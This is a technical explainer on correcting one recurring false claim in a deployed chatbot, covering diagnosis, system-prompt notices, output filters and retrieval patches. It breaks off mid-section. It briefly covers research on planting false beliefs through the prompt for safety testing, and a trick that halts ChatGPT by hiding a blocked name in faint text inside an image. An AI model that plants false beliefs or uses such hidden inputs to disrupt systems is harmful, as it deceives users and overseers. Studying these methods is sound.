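# Correcting one specific falsehood in a deployed language model and verifying that the fix holds

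## Where a model's false claim comes from and what a correction has to change

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of documents. Some of its answers contain false statements, called hallucinations, about real people, companies, medicines or events. A few of these recur, so different users who ask about the same firm get the same wrong account of it, and some of those affected have gone to regulators and courts. Correcting one such falsehood, the target claim, means changing the system so that it stops making that claim, without changing anything else it does.

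The operator, the company that runs the system for the public, can try to correct a falsehood in four main ways. It can change the system prompt, a text placed before every conversation that users usually do not see. It can add a correction to the documents that the system looks up before it answers (a retrieval patch). It can train the finished model further on new examples (fine-tuning). Or it can compute a small change to the model's internal numbers that targets a single fact (weight editing). These remedies act on different parts of the system, so the operator has to know which part produces the falsehood before choosing one.

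In an invented example, a chatbot tells users that the state attorney general sued Alder Valley Solar, a solar panel installer, in 2023 and that the company was founded in 2009. No such lawsuit existed, and the company was actually founded in 2014.

### How a deployed system produces an answer

The core of the system is its weights, billions of numbers that training has fixed. The model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and from the weights and all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. Write θ for the weights, *s* for the system prompt, *h* for the earlier conversation, *c* for any pages the system has retrieved and *q* for the user's question. The probability of an answer made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ is then

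$$P(a \mid s,h,c,q)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P_\theta(a_k \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1},s,h,c,q)$$

A model may give a false founding year for a company because the falsehood is in its weights. Training rewards agreement with the documents, whether or not they are true, so a common falsehood can outrank a rare fact. Or the weights may hold nothing about the company. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) took 111 wrong answers to questions on obscure subjects and asked the model about the first wrong fact in each as a separate question. The models got 2 of the 111 right. In nearly all these cases, the model had no correct answer stored and had filled the gap with a false one.

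A false claim can also easily come from the retrieved pages, even when the model would answer correctly without them. In a separate experiment, Sadi and colleagues hid one false line among true statements and asked models about it. Every model that had at least 410 million parameters (weights) and used attention, the mechanism behind most current chatbots, repeated the false line in at least 94.6% of the longer texts. The rate hardly fell for facts that the models answered correctly without the text. These models were small and were prompted with worked examples to answer only from the text, so a commercial chatbot may repeat planted falsehoods less often.

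The false claim can also come from the user. The question "Why did the attorney general sue Alder Valley Solar?" assumes there was a lawsuit, and a model that simply answers it will write about the lawsuit as if it were real. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tests models with 300 requests of this kind, 83 of which assume an event that never happened, such as a 2024 merger between OpenAI and Anthropic.

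A consumer product has more parts than the formula shows. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) distinguish nine layers: input handling, routing of the account to a model version, the user's settings and history, the provider's hidden instructions, sampling and reasoning settings, serving hardware, the weights, tools such as web search, and processing of the finished text.

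The same question can get different answers on different days because most chatbots pick each token at random, in proportion to the computed probabilities. This is called sampling. If the model gives "2009" a probability of 0.6 and "2014" a probability of 0.3, about six in ten users will see the wrong year and three in ten the right one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the system always takes the most probable token. Answers can still vary at that setting. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

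The cause was the server's workload. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which the chips add figures, so rounding makes the sums differ slightly. When Thinking Machines switched to arithmetic routines that do not depend on the number of requests, all 1,000 texts matched. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips have similar effects, especially in models that reason at length before answering, where a tiny early difference can grow.

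### Finding the faulty layer

Diagnosis starts with reproducing the claim. The tester puts the original question to the consumer product many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and keeps every answer together with its citations. One attempt shows little. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, ran 401 test questions three times each under four conditions, and in the least stable condition about 21% of the questions drew inconsistent answers. A rare claim is easy to miss altogether: a tester who asked about Feynman ten times would fail to see "New York City" on more than nine occasions out of ten. (How many runs are enough is a statistical question of its own.)

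The test questions should also vary in wording. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, collected questions that models had answered wrongly and found that the same models answered some of them correctly in another form, such as multiple choice. Some test questions should mention the lawsuit, and others should only ask for a profile of the company. If the model mentions the lawsuit only when the user does so first, the fault is in how it handles false premises.

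Next the tester turns web search off and repeats the questions. If the claim disappears, it probably came from a retrieved page; otherwise it comes from the weights or the system prompt. Some products don't let users turn search off. In Gemini, for example, Wang and colleagues had to add a request not to use it. Turning search off may also change the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that chats with web search on use different versions of Claude's system prompt from the published one. The operator can avoid this problem by keeping its own system prompt fixed, but an outsider who turns search off may be changing both.

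The third comparison is between the product and the bare model, which developers reach through an API (a channel for requests from other software). Anthropic's updates to the system prompt of its apps, for example, do not apply to its API. If the bare model also makes the claim, the weights are the likely source. If only the product makes it, the layers around the model are suspect. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to seven chatbot systems and the matching APIs between March and May 2026. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and 3.9 points higher on a benchmark of factual knowledge. In the five systems for which copies of the hidden system prompts existed, adding the best available copies reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Differences in behaviour can be much larger than these differences in score. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026)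 found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API. An outsider can therefore show that the product and the model differ, but cannot tell why. An operator can look for the cause by starting from the bare model and adding its own layers back one at a time.

Finally, someone has to read the cited pages. They must be the pages from the runs that produced the claim, since Encarnación and colleagues found that ChatGPT and its API had only about 4% of their cited web addresses in common, even with the same questions. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) splits the work of a search-based system into two factors:

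$$P(a \mid q)=P_\phi(c \mid q)\,P_\theta(a \mid q,c)$$

The first factor is the chance that the search component φ fetches page *c*, and the second is the chance that the model writes answer *a* once it has that page. If a cited page reports a lawsuit against Alder Valley Solar, the fault is in the source or in the search that chose it. If the page is about another company with a similar name, or mentions no lawsuit, the model misread it or added the claim from its weights, and correcting the page will do little.

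Suppose that in the invented case the lawsuit appears in 14 of 50 answers with search on and in none of 50 with search off, and that the cited page is a trade blog post that confuses two firms. Suppose also that the year 2009 appears about equally often with search on, with search off, and in the bare model. The operator then has two faults, one in the search results and one in the model itself, and one remedy is unlikely to fix both.

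### What a correction has to achieve

The two claims also need different kinds of correction. Correcting the founding year means replacing the wrong year with 2014 (a substitution), while correcting the lawsuit claim means removing it without replacing it (a retraction).

Research on editing has focused on substitutions. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) define an edit as changing a triple (*h*, *r*, *t*) into (*h*, *r*, *t*\*), where *h* is a subject, *r* a relation and *t* an object. Correcting the founding year fits this definition, because (Alder Valley Solar, founding year, 2009) becomes (Alder Valley Solar, founding year, 2014). Correcting the lawsuit claim doesn't fit, because there is no *t*\*. Acceptable replies include a plain denial, a statement that no such case is on record, and a company profile that doesn't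 mention a lawsuit.

Ren and colleagues score an edit on four measures. Let *f*⁰ be the model before a single correction and *f*¹ the model after it. 𝟙{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average over a set of questions *x* with right answers *y*.

$$\text{Efficacy}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim E}\;\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f^1(y'\mid x)=y\}$$

$$\text{Generalization}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim N(E)}\;\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f^1(y'\mid x)=y\}$$

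$$\text{Locality}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O(E)}\;\mathbb{1}\{f^1(x)=f^0(x)\}$$

$$\text{Portability}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(E)}\;\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f^1(y'\mid x)=y\}$$

Efficacy, which many papers call reliability, tests the original question (the set *E*). Generalization tests rewordings of that question, *N*(*E*). Portability tests questions whose answers follow from the corrected fact, *D*(*E*). These implied changes are called ripple effects, and Ren and colleagues note that many studies don't test them. Locality tests unrelated questions, *O*(*E*), and compares the model's new answers with its old ones rather than with the truth, so a model that was wrong about something else gets full marks if it repeats the same wrong answer.

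| Measure | Founding year (substitution) | Lawsuit (retraction) |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | What is Alder Valley Solar's founding year? | Did the state attorney general sue Alder Valley Solar in 2023? |
| Generalization | In which year did Alder Valley Solar start up? | Has Alder Valley Solar ever faced legal action by its state? |
| Portability | How old was Alder Valley Solar in 2024? (10, not 15) | Do any state lawsuits count against hiring Alder Valley Solar? |
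| Locality | Where is Alder Valley Solar's head office? | Which companies did that attorney general really sue in 2023? |

For the lawsuit, the formulas need a substitute for the single right answer *y*. The simplest substitute is the recurrence rate, the probability that the corrected system repeats the target claim when asked a relevant question.

A published score also depends on what counts as success. According to *MetaKE* (2026), an edit succeeds on CounterFact, a widely used editing benchmark, if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it never writes the new answer. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) reports that one weight-editing method scored 86.6% under this rule on GPT-J, an older model, but 46.2% when the model had to write the answer. Automatic checks of written answers also make mistakes.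 One answer about where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked contained the expected word "Rome", but only as his birthplace. Users see written answers, so an operator should give most weight to scores that come from reading them.

### Why experiments with implanted falsehoods may mislead

Most experiments on correction take a model that gives the right answer and make it give a wrong one, which is the reverse of what an operator wants. Pohl and colleagues explain that on an earlier benchmark of true facts, unedited models often already gave the "new" answers high scores, which left little to measure. CounterFact therefore uses false targets that the training data would not have contained. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) continues the practice, instructing its automatic grader to treat the counterfactual answer as authoritative and ignore real-world knowledge.

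Studies that implant falsehoods could make correction look harder than it is, because an implanted falsehood has to displace something that many documents support. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Their best method often worked for the plausible ones, but those that contradicted basic knowledge did not hold up under scrutiny. Little else in a model's weights depends on the founding year of a small solar company, so changing it to 2014 should be easier than changing the law of gravity. The side effects may also be smaller, since Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that training on a false fact damaged a model's general conduct more the more strongly the model still favoured the true one.

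A false claim can also be easier to correct when it replaces a fact the model knows, because an editing method then has a stable association to find and overwrite. When the model is only filling a gap, its wrong answer may change with the wording of the question, and a fix for one wording may not work for another. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that, for the model, an update that contradicts what it has learned is like a false fact, even when the update is true. A falsehood repeated on hundreds of web pages may therefore be as hard to dislodge as a well-known truth.

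The best evidence that published editing scores are too high comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested edits on real errors. They showed that on three common datasets, one model already answered between 37% and 61% of the questions correctly before any edit. They then built a benchmark using only questions that each model had got wrong. One fine-tuning method that had scored almost 100% on the older datasets scored around 60% on the new benchmark for two of the three models. The new benchmark also used different questions, so selecting for wrong answers may not explain the whole drop.

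Which bias matters more for a given claim probably depends on how strongly the weights encode it, which the reproduction test can roughly indicate. If the model gives a particular year in 95 of 100 answers under every wording, with search off, the claim is much more like the entrenched facts in the implanting experiments than if the year appears in only 10.

There is little evidence either way on retractions. Some of the false events that Slocum and colleagues implanted resemble retractions because they deny something that happened. In one, the golfer Dustin Johnson turns down a move to the LIV Golf tour. But even these gave the model a detailed alternative story to learn. The operator of the Alder Valley chatbot can only teach the model that there was no lawsuit.

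## Correcting the claim in the system prompt, or blocking it in the output

The quickest remedy is to add a correction to the system prompt. The operator edits a text file, and every conversation started afterwards includes the correction. The weights stay the same, and in the formula for the probability of an answer, only the system prompt changes, from *s* to *s′*.

The extra text shifts the odds between the right answer and the wrong one. For the founding year of Alder Valley Solar, call the size of this shift *B*:

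$$\frac{P(2014\mid s',q)}{P(2009\mid s',q)}=B\cdot\frac{P(2014\mid s,q)}{P(2009\mid s,q)}$$

With the earlier probabilities of 0.6 for 2009 and 0.3 for 2014, the odds of the right year, 2014, against 2009 are 1 to 2. To get 99 right answers for every wrong one, the correction has to multiply those odds by 198. If the model gave 2009 in 95 of 100 answers and 2014 in only one, the correction would have to multiply them by 9,405. The same sentence may therefore be enough to correct a guess that fills a gap but too weak to correct an entrenched falsehood. *B* also varies with the wording of the question and the rest of the conversation, so one successful test doesn't establish its value. Because the old association is still in the weights, the wrong year can return as soon as someone deletes the correction.

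### Wording the correction

A weak correction for the running example would be:

> The attorney general did not sue Alder Valley Solar in 2023.

This is true, but it leaves the founding year alone. It gives the model no guidance for a user who asks how the lawsuit ended, or for a search result that reports the lawsuit as fact. The model may also start mentioning lawsuits in ordinary profiles of the company, or deny a real lawsuit that someone files later. A better version would be:

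> Alder Valley Solar is a solar panel installer. It was founded in 2014, not 2009. As of December 1, 2026, court records show no lawsuit by the state attorney general against it. A trade blog reports one because it confuses the company with another firm. If a user asks about the lawsuit or assumes it happened, say that no such case is on record. If a court or the attorney general has published something newer, go by that. Do not bring up lawsuits or this notice unless a user raises the lawsuit first.

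The date limits the denial to events up to the time of the check. The sentence about the blog explains why the model should rely on the notice over a page it has just retrieved. The instruction about users who assume the lawsuit happened covers false premises, and the last sentence is meant to keep the topic out of other conversations. The drawback is that the better version has eight times as many words as the weak one.

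### Real corrections in Anthropic's prompts

Some of the core system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps contain corrections of this kind. The simplest is a substitution in *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026), which has the model recommend the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of the one run by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), "because NEDA has been permanently disconnected".

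A better-known notice concerns the 2024 US presidential election. It states that "Donald Trump won the presidency over Kamala Harris", gives his inauguration date as January 20, 2025, and asks Claude not to mention this "unless it is relevant to the user's query". The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks these prompts, was already quoting the notice in May 2025. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggests it was needed because Trump had spent years falsely claiming to have won the 2020 election, and models had become very good at answering that he hadn't. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, writes that a model without the notice would deny that Trump was president. If he is right, models had learned to rebut the false claim about 2020 so well that they also denied Trump's win in 2024. Willison reports no test of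 this explanation.

The notice serves different purposes in different models. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, points out that it also appeared in the prompt of a Claude model whose knowledge ended in October 2024, before the vote. For that model, it supplied a missing fact. Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge runs to the end of January 2025, so its training data probably covered the result, and the notice reinforces a fact the model may have learned only weakly. In April 2026, Anthropic dropped the notice from the prompt of Claude Opus 4.7, whose knowledge runs to January 2026. The notice was still in Haiku 4.5's prompt on November 9, 2026.

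In June 2026 Anthropic had something new to correct, this time about its own products. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that a US government export directive forced Fable 5 offline within three days. Anthropic says it suspended both models on June 12, the export controls ended on June 30 and access returned on July 1. Willison (2026) quotes the company's June 30 announcement that the Department of Commerce had lifted the controls.

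Claude models with earlier training data have no record of these events and might tell a user that they never happened. Anthropic addressed this with a notice in Opus 5's system prompt (*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The notice lists the four dates and states that they fall after the model's training data, "so Claude knows about them only from this notice". If a user asks, Claude is to confirm the events, and "it doesn't deny the suspension happened". The notice also links to Anthropic's statement, tells Claude to describe the controls fairly without sharing opinions, and warns that things may have changed since. It was in the first version of the prompt, dated July 24, 2026, and its wording was unchanged on November 9. Willison (2026), who quoted it on August 9, describes its purpose as preventing incorrect answers about the export controls.

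This correction stops a model from denying a real event, while the operator of the Alder Valley chatbot, in correcting the lawsuit claim, has to stop a model from affirming an event that didn't happen. It still has most of the parts of the better version above: dates, a source, an instruction for the question users are likely to ask, and a way for newer information to override it.

Anthropic had earlier relied on a general rule. When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, Claude could not give the new timing because its training data ended in April. According to *Elections and AI in 2024* (Anthropic, 2024), Anthropic responded by making the cutoff date clearer in the system prompt and in a banner on the site. Claude Sonnet 3.5's system prompt, which Anthropic keeps in an archive, lets the model discuss events after the cutoff "without ever confirming or denying that the events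 occurred". This rule covers every such event, but it leaves the user without an answer. It also does not address the Alder Valley claims, which concern years that the training data covers.

### How readily a model accepts a fact from its prompt

Anthropic publishes these notices without success rates. The nearest measurements come from Sutradhar and Roger (2026). Their paper, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, has a different aim, which is to make a model treat any statement in its prompt as its own knowledge so that researchers can give it false beliefs in safety tests. Their baseline was Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, before any training of their own. They put one false fact between special tags in the system prompt and asked questions that depended on it. Another model judged the answers, including the written reasoning before them.

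On simple questions the untrained model had a belief rate of 0.09. This belief rate is stricter than the usual one because an answer counts only if it follows the fact and never refers to the prompt as its source. A response containing a phrase such as "the provided facts say" scores as a failure. In a separate run with 80 facts and eight responses to each, the model followed the fact in 30% of responses but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%, so nearly three quarters of the answers that followed the fact scored as failures.

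The strict rule makes sense for Sutradhar and Roger because a model that attributes a fact to its prompt may only be playing along, and its behaviour then reveals little about what it would do if it believed the fact. In a correction, the attribution is harmless, since a user who reads "according to the information I have been given, the company's founding year is 2014" still has the right year. The 30% figure is therefore the relevant one for corrections. The exception is when the conversation is about something else, because any mention of the notice would then introduce the lawsuit to someone who had never heard of it.

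Even 30% would be a poor result for a correction, but the test was harder than an operator's task. The prompt contained only the fact, with no instruction to use it, and the facts were false, some absurdly so, such as light travelling more slowly than sound. Sutradhar and Roger also used a method that translates the model's intermediate computations into likely words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. The count averaged 0.534 just after the model had read a false fact and 0.007 just after a true one.

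So the untrained model was reacting to the falsity of what it read, and it should resist a true correction less, at least where it has no firm answer already. If the falsehood is entrenched, the model may treat a true correction as false and resist it as much as it did these facts. The model is also small by 2026 standards, and the experiment doesn't show how often Claude or ChatGPT would follow a well-written notice.

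The results under push-back were worse. The tester first asked the model whether the prompted fact was accurate, then asked whether it was sure, since reliable sources contradicted it, and finally claimed to have checked authoritative references and told it to correct itself. The untrained model still asserted the fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, or about 2 of 320. This looks like near-total collapse, but a conversation counted only if the model had asserted the fact from the start, so the 0.6% also reflects cases where it never accepted the fact at all. The user in the test was also right, and a good model should give way. For the founding year, an operator needs a model that holds on against a user who is wrong. (Facts that training has put into the weights withstand this kind of pressure better, as a later section describes.)

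### Limits of a correction in the prompt

A correction in a system prompt applies only to the product that uses that prompt. Anthropic's notices don't reach its API, so people who use other companies' products built on Claude may still hear the falsehood. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API in May 2025 which model it was, it answered "Claude, an AI assistant created by Anthropic", without the model name that the apps' prompt supplies. Anthropic also reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt.

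Even within one product, each model has its own prompt. The notice about the export controls was in Opus 5's prompt from July 24, 2026, but it first appears in Haiku 4.5's published prompts on October 7, 75 days later. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts of Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. When he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule that was missing from its published prompt, the model attributed the rule to extra blocks of text that depend on which features are switched on. An operator has to list all of these prompts and blocks before it can say that a correction covers the product.

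Each correction also lengthens the prompt. The notice about the export controls is about 140 words long, so a thousand corrections of that length would add 140,000 words to the start of every conversation, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one user. A long prompt is also more likely to contain conflicting instructions. Haiku 4.5's current prompt includes an instruction to avoid confirming or denying claims about events after January 2025, and another to confirm the suspension of June 2026. The second is clearly an exception to the first, but a model may sometimes apply the general rule instead.

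Outdated instructions in a system prompt can make a model perform worse. Gwern's *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* describes a user who complained that Claude 4 models could not do even the simplest copyediting of his blog posts. The cause was an old system prompt he had written for ChatGPT. This is a single anecdote, and the prompt was much broader than a factual correction, but it is a reason to remove correction notices that are no longer needed.

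Removing a correction also requires a test. Anthropic could drop the election notice from Opus 4.7's prompt because newer training data covered the election. A correction to a small company's founding year may still be needed, since the next model may learn 2009 from the same sources as the last one. Even a style rule can be needed again after it is removed. The prompt of Opus 4.6 told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison noticed that the rule was missing from Opus 4.7's prompt and presumed that the new model no longer overused them. By July 2026 the rule was back, in the first prompt of Opus 5. An operator should ask each new model the original questions without the correction in the prompt, and delete the correction only if the answers are right.

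A notice may also lead the model to raise its topic unasked. Willison calls this a classic problem with system prompts, which "really like to talk about what's in them", because their text is so much longer than a typical first question. He later asked Fable 5.1 for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, a request that appears as an example in its system prompt. The model declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl, almost word for word as in Anthropic's sample answer, though a close match was likely because the request was identical. Willison wondered whether axolotls would now turn up slightly more often elsewhere, but he didn't test it. For a retraction, unprompted mentions are the side effect to measure first. The operator can ask for 200 ordinary profiles of Alder Valley Solar with and without the notice and count how many mention a lawsuit. An unprompted "there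 is no record of a lawsuit" is accurate, but the company may dislike it almost as much as the original claim.

Finally, long conversations may weaken the correction. As the conversation grows, the notice becomes a smaller and more distant part of the model's input. In its prompts of October 2025, Anthropic stated that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations", and described reminders that the system adds to the end of the user's message to counter this. An operator could put a correction into such a reminder whenever the company's name comes up. The conversation may also contain the falsehood already. Users of Claude's apps can switch models partway through, so an earlier answer may come from a model whose prompt had no correction, and the next model reads that answer as part of the history *h*. Tests should therefore include questions asked late in a conversation, some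 of them after the model has given the wrong year.

The prompt is still a reasonable place to start. Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely fixed this by updating the claude.ai prompt. It planned to address the problem in the training of later models. An operator can handle a factual error the same way, using a notice in the prompt to protect users while it works on the sources or the weights.

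### Blocking the claim in the output

An output filter is a separate program that reads the model's answer as it appears and stops it if the text matches a forbidden pattern. The filter changes neither the prompt nor the weights, so the model is as likely as before to produce the false claim.

The best-known example came to light in late November 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Users and reporters soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier produced false and damaging claims about both men. One was that Hood had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. He had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged the name Mayer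 by mistake, and within days ChatGPT could write it again. The other names were still blocked at that point.

The filter stopped the false claims about Hood by blocking everything about him, including the true account of his role. It also affected everyone else with one of the blocked names. Anyone could trigger it on purpose. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that the name David Mayer, in faint type inside an image, was enough to halt a chat. A filter that matches names also misses the same false claim when it refers to Hood as "the mayor who exposed the bribery case".

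A name filter would do very well on recurrence and very badly on efficacy. If ChatGPT can't write "Alder Valley Solar", it almost never repeats the lawsuit claim, so the recurrence rate is close to zero. Efficacy is zero too, because it also can't answer that the founding year is 2014 or that no lawsuit is on record. A correction has to leave the user with a true statement, or at least with a profile that is accurate without the claim, whereas suppression only removes statements. The recurrence rate alone doesn't show whether a claim was corrected or suppressed.

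A narrower filter would look for the claim instead of the name. A second model could read each draft, decide whether it asserts that the attorney general sued the company, and send it back for rewriting if it does. Suppose that the system makes the claim in a share *p* of relevant answers and the filter catches a share *c* of those. The recurrence rate is then

$$R=p\,(1-c)$$

The lawsuit appears in 14 of 50 answers, so *p* is 0.28, and a filter that catches 90% of cases lowers the rate to 0.028, or about one answer in 36. If the filter also blocks 5% of the correct answers, another 3.6% of users lose a good reply. Such mistakes are likely because a correct answer like "No such lawsuit is on record" shares most of its words with the false claim.

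An operator can also use the prompt to suppress a claim while still helping the user. Between July and October 2026 Anthropic added guidance on children's medicines to Opus 5's prompt. If Claude can't find the product's label, it gives no dose from memory and refers the user to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Anthropic did not have to correct each wrong dose, and a parent still learns where to find the right one. This works for medicines because every product has an official label. For the founding year of a small company, the operator may first have to make sure that a reliable source exists and that the system reads it.

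## Correcting the claim in the sources the model reads

If the system looks up documents before it answers, the operator can put the correction in those documents instead of in the system prompt, so that the model reads it only when it is relevant to the question. This changes the retrieved text *c* in the formula for the probability of an answer, but not the weights or the system prompt.

The operator can repair or remove the page that carries the error, which keeps the error out of the model's input, or add a record that contradicts the error, which is a retrieval patch. In the running example, the lawsuit claim came from a trade blog, so removing that page deals with the cause. The year 2009 came from the model's weights, so there is no page to remove and only an added record can help.

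### Repairing or removing the page

The operator's options depend on who owns the page. The operator can rewrite the sentence in its own help center or product database. It must then update the search index, which holds a copy of each page, usually cut into passages. For each passage, the index also stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Until the software processes the page again, the old passage stays in the index and the model keeps reading it.

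The operator can't edit a page on the open web, but it can ask the blog for a correction and exclude the page from its own search results in the meantime. Exclusion suits a retraction because the model then reads nothing about a lawsuit that could prompt it to mention one. With search off, the lawsuit appeared in none of 50 answers, so the recurrence rate should fall close to zero once the blog is excluded, unless another page repeats the story. But exclusion gives the model no evidence that the lawsuit is fictitious. A user who has read the blog may still ask how the case ended, and an explicit denial serves that user better.

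### Adding a correction record

A simple published procedure for this is Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which He, Song and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. For Alder Valley Solar, the operator would first store two records:

> The founding year of Alder Valley Solar, a solar panel installer, is 2014, not 2009.

> As of December 1, 2026, court records show no lawsuit by the state attorney general against Alder Valley Solar, a solar panel installer. A trade blog reports one because it confuses the company with another firm.

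The records are separate because each gets its own embedding, and a combined record would probably match questions about either claim less closely. Suppose a user now asks, "How long has Alder Valley Solar been around?" The system then takes these steps:

1. It computes the question's embedding, compares it with the embedding of every stored record, and picks the *k* closest records, for example three.
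2. It shows those records to the language model together with the question. The model has to return the record that best matches what the question asks, or the words "no relevant fact".
3. It places the chosen record in the prompt under the label "Updated Fact", with an instruction to answer from it.
4. The model answers that the company has been around for about 12 years. If no record passed step 2, the model answers from the question alone.

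The SCR prompt also requires an answer "without any explanation", which suits a benchmark. A chatbot operator would remove that instruction, and might ask the model to give the record's date whenever it relies on the denial.

### Deciding whether a question is in scope

Step 2 is needed because similarity is an unreliable guide to whether a record applies. SCR measures the similarity between question *q* and record *d* by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

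$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A system without step 2 could fetch the record whenever the similarity reaches some threshold. The table shows invented scores for the founding-year record and a threshold of 0.70.

| Question | Does the record apply? | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
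| In what year did Alder Valley Solar start? | Yes | 0.91 | Record fetched |
| In what year did Alder Valley Roofing start? | No | 0.78 | False trigger |
| Is Alder Valley, who quoted me for panels, new to the business? | Yes | 0.62 | Miss |
| How do I clean solar panels? | No | 0.35 | Record not fetched |

The false trigger may lead the model to give the roofing firm's founding year as 2014, and the miss leaves the user with 2009. Raising the threshold to 0.80 prevents only the false trigger, and lowering it to 0.60 prevents only the miss. No threshold works for all four questions, because the question about the roofing firm scores higher than one of the questions about the solar company.

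The idea of storing corrections outside the model and training a program to judge their scope goes back to SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. SERAC adds two small models to the main one, *f*. A scope classifier *g* estimates the probability that a question *x* falls within the scope of a stored correction *z*. A second model *h* writes the answer if it does. With *z*\* as the correction that gets the highest probability, the system's output is

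$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}h(z^*,x) & \text{if } g(z^*,x)\ge 0.5\\ f(x) & \text{if } g(z^*,x)<0.5\end{cases}$$

The main version of the classifier also compares embeddings. It treats the negative squared distance between them as the logarithm of the probability, so the cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.83. Unlike a plain threshold, this method adjusts the embeddings by training on pairs of corrections and questions labelled as in or out of scope. Some of the pairs in the paper are deliberately hard. For instance, a correction about the type of the ship USS Lawrence should not affect a question about the type of USS Sumner. An operator could train the classifier on similar pairs about Alder Valley Roofing. The drawback is that *h*, not the chatbot, writes the answer, which works for a founding year but less well for a request to compare three installers.

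GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), makes the decision inside the model. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers as it processes a question. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) explains that GRACE stores the original question's list at one layer as a key, along with a radius and a replacement value that leads to the right answer. If a new question's list lies within the radius of the nearest key, the model continues from the replacement value. Otherwise it computes as before. A larger starting radius lets each key cover more unseen questions. With a small starting radius of 0.1, GRACE needed 547 keys to cover 60% of the unseen questions.

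In practice the radius can be far too small. A study by He and colleagues found that an open model with GRACE answered 60.34% of the original questions correctly but only 2.69% of the reworded ones, hardly more than the 2.40% it got right before any correction. But Ren and colleagues found that GRACE left every answer to unrelated questions unchanged.

SCR errs in the other direction, often changing answers to unrelated questions. In tests by Ren and colleagues with 100 stored records, the model answered 80% of the original questions and 78% of the reworded ones correctly when SCR fetched only the closest record. Fetching three raised this to 95% and 87%, since the right record only had to be among the three. With 1,000 stored records, these scores fell to 86% and 80%. But only about 65% of answers to unrelated questions stayed word for word the same with a single correction stored, and only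 46% with many. The weights had not changed, so the differences must come from what SCR added to the prompt, probably including records that should have failed step 2. Some of the differences may be harmless changes of wording. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes in step 2, but an operator should test it on questions about similar companies.

### How often models follow a retrieved text

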